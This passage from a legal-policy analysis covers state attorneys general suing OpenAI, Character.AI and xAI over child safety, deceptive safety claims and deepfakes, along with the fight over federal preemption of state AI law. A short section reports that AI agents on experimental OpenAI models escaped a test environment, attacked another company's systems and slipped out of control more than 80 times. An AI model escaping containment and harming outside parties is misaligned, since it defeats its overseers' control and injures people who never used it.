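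Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They said any sale of the business or its data must address child safety and the private conversations the company holds, many about users' mental health and relationships. The Illinois Attorney General's Office said the states' investigation had identified "potential" violations. Character.AI had by then restricted minors' access to some features, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse these voluntary restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the filing only reserved the states' right to object later.

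Bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from suing to enforce consumer law, but the state has to seek any money alongside other creditors. If the company sells for about $20 million, most of a large penalty would go unpaid. Conditions on the sale could matter more because they could bind the chatbots' next operator.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts four claims under the state's UDAP law, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraud and public nuisance. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. The state should therefore avoid the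 jurisdictional problem that defeated Vermont's case against Clearview.

The deception claim is the most conventional. Florida quotes OpenAI's advertising that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of a model as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and complains that they do not mention its errors. A court might dismiss the line about experts as sales talk, and OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT's screen warns users that it can make mistakes. The statement about teen safety is more specific, so it is easier to test.

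Florida also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented its safety testing. According to the complaint, the company moved up the 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google release by a day, and cut months of necessary testing to one week. If internal documents confirm this, OpenAI's safety claims will be the kind of untested claims that Massachusetts described in its advisory. So far, the allegation rests largely on news reports and former employees' accounts.

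A third part of the deception claim is that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as human by using first-person pronouns and emotional language. This part is much less certain, because a reasonable consumer who opens an app called an AI chatbot knows that it is not a person, even if its style makes them more likely to trust it.

The unfairness claim depends less on what OpenAI told anyone. Florida alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate testing or age checks, failed to warn of its dangers, and built in features that encourage compulsive use. As evidence of substantial injury, the state describes several deaths, including the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. But a judge would have to weigh these harms against ChatGPT's benefits to other users, unless the state challenges a narrower practice, such as the lack of age checks.

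Some of the research cited in Florida's complaint is weaker evidence than the state suggests. In one study, people who used AI to diagnose an illness did no better than people without it. That result contradicts advertising that presents ChatGPT as a health adviser, but it isn't evidence that the advice left people worse off on average. In another study, participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier. They chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use.

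The unconscionability claim looks like the weakest of the four. Florida law requires both a lack of meaningful choice and contract terms that unreasonably favor one side. ChatGPT's users have to accept its terms or go without, but the state does not identify a term that unreasonably favors OpenAI. It instead repeats the allegations behind its other claims, that OpenAI misled people about safety and left out safeguards.

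### Borrowing a federal standard

The fourth UDAP claim relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The act covers services directed to children and services whose operators actually know they are dealing with a child. Florida says OpenAI collects this information without consent. Under Florida's UDAP law, breaking another law against unfair or deceptive practices is also a UDAP violation.

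Congress lets state attorneys general enforce COPPA directly, but only in federal court. The Florida Attorney General's Office therefore wrote that it was suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and disclaimed any federal claim. The office relies on state law for its right to sue and uses COPPA as the standard of conduct.

The case nevertheless went to federal court, but a judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling was a victory for Florida's way of pleading, which other attorneys general can copy. Florida must still prove that OpenAI violated COPPA, which requires showing that the company knew it was collecting data from children under 13. General news reports that children use ChatGPT may not be enough.

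Also in September, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside safeguards. The motion was apparently still undecided in early December. The order would go well beyond a normal consumer-protection remedy, such as correcting an advertisement. Florida's statute covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value. Training a model that nobody can yet buy does not obviously fit that definition. The state's better argument is that OpenAI will release the model eventually, and that a court should not have to wait until consumers are hurt.

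### What counts as one violation

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, but the statute's phrase "each such violation" leaves unclear how to count them. The state lists five kinds of misstatement or omission in its deception claim. If a judge treated each kind as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $50,000, a very small amount for OpenAI.

Florida also alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If the judge found that the company had unlawfully collected data from 20,000 of them and counted one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Counting one violation for each of 2 million adult and child users would raise the maximum to $20 billion, and counting each conversation as a violation would raise it further. A judge can impose much less than the maximum, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines also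 limits the total.

Courts have accepted large violation counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, as violations rather than treating the whole campaign as one. An attorney general with OpenAI's records could try counting the company's advertisements the same way.

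### The suits of autumn 2026

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share outside lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical, so the eight filings are not independent judgments about the evidence. The same legal theory still has eight more chances to succeed, because each judge will apply a different state's statute and none has to follow another's ruling.

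The suits repeat much of Florida's case but focus more on safety testing. The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented itself as careful about safety while it rushed out releases. Their examples include its nonprofit origins, a promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. The computing promise would be particularly useful to the states because company records should show whether OpenAI kept it. Montana adds claims under its privacy law.

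The suits against OpenAI follow the model of earlier litigation against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over social media and children, making similar claims about safety promises, addictive design and children's data. Meta settled in August 2026. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the OpenAI suits as following a consumer-protection "playbook" that won $942 million from Meta. The settlement shows that such claims can produce money, but it doesn't show that they would succeed against a chatbot.

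The newest claims concern autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. The eight states use OpenAI's account of the incident to argue that its products are dangerous, and Iowa has a separate count about testing such agents.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, centers on the company's public claims about how it tested its models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80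 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information. Bonta's office had negotiated safety commitments from OpenAI a year earlier.

Bonta relies on existing law, namely California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. An escaped agent could harm people and organizations that have never used an OpenAI product, so this is not the usual case of a misled customer. But the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair business practices more generally, and nuisance law protects the public. If a judge accepts this theory, attorneys general could use existing law to challenge how a company develops a model, even before the company sells it. OpenAI can argue that a consumer statute was never meant to govern laboratory security.

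Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI on October 23. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that he wants a court to block minors from ChatGPT and appoint an evaluator who must approve every new model. His press release repeats a sentence from Florida's complaint almost word for word. Klibanoff also notes that Elon Musk, who owns a competing chatbot, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and that Texas had taken no action over that chatbot's sexual deepfakes. The allegations against OpenAI may still be true, but these facts are a reason to judge them by the evidence rather than by the number of states suing.

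Oregon sued OpenAI for $2.035 billion on November 17, according to the state justice department's announcement, Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). At the state's maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, that would equal 81,400 willful violations. But OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes the money as compensation for Oregonians, which the state would have to justify by their losses.

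### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI answered the October suits by pointing to ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026 with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The new features may reduce future harm, but most of the states' examples come from earlier versions. The states can also use the new features to argue that a safer design was possible all along.

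Causation is likely to be one of the hardest issues in court. When Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. An attorney general can avoid part of this dispute by challenging deceptive advertising, because a state can usually obtain a penalty for a misleading claim without proving that it injured anyone. The state must still prove causation to recover damages, to win negligence or product liability claims, and, in most states, to show the injury that makes a practice unfair.

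A company can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. The closest ruling comes from a private suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of her claims proceed, including one under Florida's UDAP law. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She allowed product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

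Attorneys general have good reason to cite *Garcia*, but it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and left the speech question open. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could weigh the evidence or an appeals court could review the decision.

The speech defense also works better against some claims than others. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so it offers OpenAI little help if the company made false claims about its testing. It is a more serious obstacle if a state wants to punish particular answers. Paxton's proposed evaluator might face the strongest objection, because OpenAI could call the evaluator a censor whose permission the company needs before publishing.

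Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, protected social media companies in many earlier cases. It is a weak defense for chatbot companies because it does not cover content that a company helped to create, even in part, and ChatGPT writes its own answers. Character.AI has a slightly better argument because users wrote the descriptions of its characters, though its model still wrote the replies. The court in *Garcia* did not rule on this argument because the company had not raised Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. The statute also does not protect what a company says about its own product.

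### The Biden robocall

Only one prominent state case over AI-generated content has reached a jury verdict, and the state lost. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

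Attorney General John Formella's office prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Both are crimes under the state's election laws, whether or not the caller uses AI. At trial, Kramer argued that the primary was not a real election because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate because he had not put his name on the ballot. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of every charge.

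Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, but neither of these arguments depended on how Kramer made the voice. The prosecution also had to prove the charges beyond a reasonable doubt, while an attorney general in a civil UDAP case normally has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined Kramer $6 million over the same calls, under federal rules against falsifying caller ID.

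## Joint action by the states and the dispute over federal preemption

New Hampshire prosecuted the man who commissioned a deepfake, but when attorneys general act together on deepfakes, they usually write to the companies whose products help people make or find them. A few offices draft a letter, and they or the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) circulate it for others to sign. These letters, like the 2025 letter about chatbots and children, create no legal duty.

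### Abuse images and deepfakes

In September 2023, 54 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to Congress asking it to set up an expert commission on the use of AI to exploit children and to extend bans on child sexual abuse material to AI-made images. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. That law had its own sponsors and campaigners, so the 2023 letter probably contributed little to its passage.

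In August 2025, 47 attorneys general sent letters about deepfake pornography to search engines and payment companies. They asked the search companies to restrict searches for "undressing" apps, as they already do for searches on how to build a bomb, and the payment companies to stop handling money for such tools. Losing payment services could hurt an app more than a lawsuit would, since its operator may be anonymous or abroad. Outsiders can't easily attribute any particular change to the letters, because Google had begun pushing explicit fakes down its search results in 2024 and payment companies rarely say why they drop a merchant.

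### Grok

The largest joint effort on deepfakes in 2026 concerned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Around the start of the year, users were prompting Grok to "undress" women and children in ordinary photos. *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. "Sexually suggestive" is a broad category, so the figure is not a count of illegal images.

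Thirty-five attorneys general demanded on January 23 that xAI stop Grok from making nonconsensual sexual images and remove those that remained (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). They argued that xAI had designed some of this behavior as "a feature, not a bug," according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. This argument would suit an unfairness claim. The people in the photos had often never used Grok and had no practical way to avoid the injury. Section 230 would be as weak a defense for xAI as for OpenAI.

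xAI made its main changes before the letter. The D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images acknowledges that xAI had recently taken "limited measures" that seemed to have reduced the volume. X had announced on January 14 that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. California's Rob Bonta had opened an investigation earlier that day, but Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok and Britain's online-safety regulator was investigating X. State pressure may have contributed, but the joint letter came nine days too late to explain the change.

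The signers mostly wanted the changes to last. They asked how xAI would stop Grok from producing such images, delete existing ones and suspend the users who made them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images*. The removal duty in the Take It Down Act became enforceable in May 2026, so any removals after that date are also poor evidence that the letter worked.

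### A task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

Attorneys general have also tried working with AI companies. On November 13, 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced a national task force with OpenAI, Microsoft, other developers and the Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit forum for attorneys general. The task force is meant to identify emerging problems and write "basic safeguards" for developers, with an emphasis on protecting children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025). Jackson said in the announcement from the Utah Attorney General's Office that "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait."

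The task force cannot order anyone to do anything, and Particle.news' *Utah, North Carolina AGs Launch Bipartisan AI Task Force* notes that its safeguards will be voluntary. But if a company tells the public that it follows a safeguard and then does not, an attorney general can bring an ordinary deception case against it.

Enforcers are working with companies they may have to sue, which is an obvious concern. State lawyers can learn how the products work and raise a problem before anyone is hurt, but the companies help decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard. A state that has endorsed a safeguard will find it awkward to argue in court later that it was inadequate. A company could also cite its participation as evidence of good faith when a court sets a penalty.

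Outsiders cannot easily judge the task force's effect on products because companies seldom say who persuaded them to change a design. Eleven months after the launch, eight states still sued OpenAI, in what Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* calls separate but coordinated suits. North Carolina and Utah did not sue, but neither did most other states, so this is weak evidence that the two were lenient toward a partner. Both helped lead the letter to xAI. A dispute with OpenAI or Microsoft would be a better test of their independence.

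### The moratorium of 2025

Joint letters and lawsuits depend on states' power to act. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to limit that power through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The effect on UDAP cases depends mainly on how much state law a proposal displaces. A ban on AI-specific statutes would not affect most of these cases, but a ban that also covered general consumer law could end them.

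The House's 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Forty attorneys general called the measure "sweeping and wholly destructive" in a letter covered by StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the moratorium, replied that states could still enforce traditional consumer-protection law, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025).

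Obernolte was largely right about deception cases. The bill exempted requirements under generally applicable laws if states imposed them "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions, according to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). Texas could still have investigated Pieces over its advertised error rate, because sellers of ordinary hospital software may not invent error rates either. An unfairness case would have been less secure. If Florida asked a judge to require more safety testing of ChatGPT, OpenAI could respond that no comparable non-AI product faces that requirement, and the parties would have to argue over which products are comparable to a chatbot.

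Other laws that attorneys general use would have fared worse under the bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, expected state privacy statutes to mostly survive, but she thought states would be unable to enforce their provisions on AI (Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). Those provisions include the right to opt out of profiling, which Oregon cites in its guidance. She also expected that states could still prosecute people for spreading sexual deepfakes, but that victims would lose the right to sue under state deepfake laws.

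In late June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a version that cut the ban to five years and exempted general laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* supported the change and counted unfair and deceptive practices law among the generally applicable laws that would remain exempt. Opponents, in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, predicted that technology companies would use the burden condition to challenge nearly every consumer-protection law.

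The opponents probably had the more accurate view of how cases would go, even if states won most of them. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, wrote that the new phrase would generate litigation and might remove the exemption for some general laws, such as those on facial recognition. They also expected that a company could sue to stop a state from enforcing its law. An attorney general with a simple false-advertising claim might therefore have to spend a year or more showing that the UDAP statute did not burden AI disproportionately before a court considered whether the advertisement was false. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July.

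### The executive order and its effects

Supporters of a federal ban on state AI regulation tried again that autumn. House Republicans considered adding one to the annual defense bill, and President Trump called for "one Federal Standard," according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). On November 25, NAAG sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general opposing the ban (NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025)). Congress did not pass it, and on December 11 Trump issued an executive order instead.

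The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and withhold part of the federal broadband money from states that have them. Other agencies may make grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.

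The order does not stop a UDAP suit. A president cannot displace state law by executive order, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already does. The order also does not define "State AI laws," though the only example it names is a Colorado statute written for AI. Its exception for child safety limits only what the White House may propose to Congress, so it protects less than it seems to. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

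Colorado is the clearest case of a state changing course. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI anti-discrimination law, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notifying consumers (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The suits may have hastened the rewrite, but businesses in Colorado had been fighting the original law long before the order.

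The part of the order closest to UDAP law concerns the Federal Trade Commission. On July 1, 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, it would treat an AI company as deceptive if the company steered its system's outputs toward undisclosed goals that users would not expect (Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC added that federal law impliedly preempts state laws that conflict with this scheme. Courts generally find such a conflict if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs the federal one.

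This theory could reach discrimination cases such as the one against Earnest. If a state makes a lender drop an input that helps predict default, the lender could say that the state forced it to make its model less accurate. Twenty states and the District of Columbia answered in a comment from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) that developers already shape every model's outputs through training, and that consumers expect a product to comply with the law. They added that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law preempts state law, and noted that the FTC concedes its statute contains no express preemption.

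The states have the stronger legal position. The FTC's theory depends on undisclosed goals, so a lender could often satisfy both governments by disclosing that it had adjusted its model to comply with civil-rights law. But the FTC's statement could weaken UDAP cases even if it preempts no state law. The FTC proposes that false outputs do not "in and of themselves" violate its statute when they result from technical limits. A chatbot company could cite that view in Massachusetts, where courts look to the FTC for guidance. The attorneys general objected that developers may eventually be able to prevent such errors through design. No Republican attorney general signed their comment, though two had joined a similar objection to preemption by the Federal Communications Commission in December 2025, according to Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*.

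By late November 2026, the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and its theory had not produced a court ruling.

### Congress in December 2026

Congress has not enacted general preemption of state AI laws. In March 2026, Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online-safety bills, their third attempt (PYMNTS 2026). Obernolte then worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on narrower texts.

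Their June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have preserved generally applicable law and rules on how companies deploy or offer AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The draft would not have blocked a case about ChatGPT's advertising. California's suit over OpenAI's laboratory testing also relies on general law, but OpenAI could have argued that an order changing how it tests models amounts to regulating development. The draft would have let state attorneys general seek penalties from companies that broke the new federal rules, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the federal government could put a state's case on hold by filing its own.

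The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. It too preserves general law, as well as protections for minors. A UDAP suit could proceed, though a company might invoke the ban if a judge ordered it to accept an outside auditor like the one Texas wants for OpenAI.

States that opt in could help enforce the act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A single violation lasting 30 days could cost a company up to $30 million. Florida would have to prove 3,000 willful UDAP violations to seek the same amount.

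On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," under which state laws stricter than the federal act would stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes this version more likely to advance there than a broad ban, though it may still not become law. Broadband Breakfast notes that the proposal leaves open who would decide whether a state law is stricter.

### One standard or fifty

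Supporters of a single national standard say that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups. This argument has more force against detailed AI statutes than against UDAP law, because a company can make the same truthful claims about its product in every state. Standards for unfairness do vary by state, however, and court orders can conflict. One judge could order a chatbot company to keep minors' conversations for safety review, while another orders it to delete them to protect privacy. States can reduce that risk by negotiating jointly, but they are not required to.

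A related argument is that one state's action can affect people in other states. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025). If a Texas court gave an evaluator power over every new OpenAI model, people in other states might also have to wait for the evaluator. The states' best answer is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales despite its effects on farms elsewhere. The decision makes a constitutional challenge harder, but Congress could still conclude that one state should not set terms for the rest.

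Critics also object to elected prosecutors making AI policy through guidance and settlements, without a legislative vote. Paxton's lawsuit against a competitor of his donor Musk also raises concerns about political motives. The states can reply that a company that refuses to settle can have a judge decide the case, and that voters can remove an attorney general. The Justice Department's support for xAI suggests that politics affects federal enforcement too.

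The states' first argument is that they can act quickly. In its summary of the November 2025 letter, NAAG (2025) argues that states have already passed laws against harms such as scams and deepfakes and must be able to respond as AI changes. States can open investigations quickly, as California did over Grok, but they are often slow to finish them. Vermont first sued Clearview in 2020 and still has no ruling on whether the company's conduct was unfair.

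They also claim to be closer to the people harmed, who can complain to a local office and vote against an attorney general who ignores them. This argument is persuasive when the remedy stays within the state. It is less persuasive when eight states with the same outside lawyers file nearly identical complaints, or when the remedy would change a product for everyone.

The states' strongest argument is that Congress has left gaps, and a moratorium alone would remove state rules without replacing them. Supporters of preemption can answer that Congress should fill the gaps with a federal law, and many attorneys general agree. In September 2026, 26 of them asked Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). In November, 45 urged it to pass the Senate's Kids Online Safety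 Act (Jeter, *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online*, 2026). A federal law that set minimum standards would give the attorneys general those protections and leave state statutes in force, but it would not give companies the single standard that Trump's order promised.
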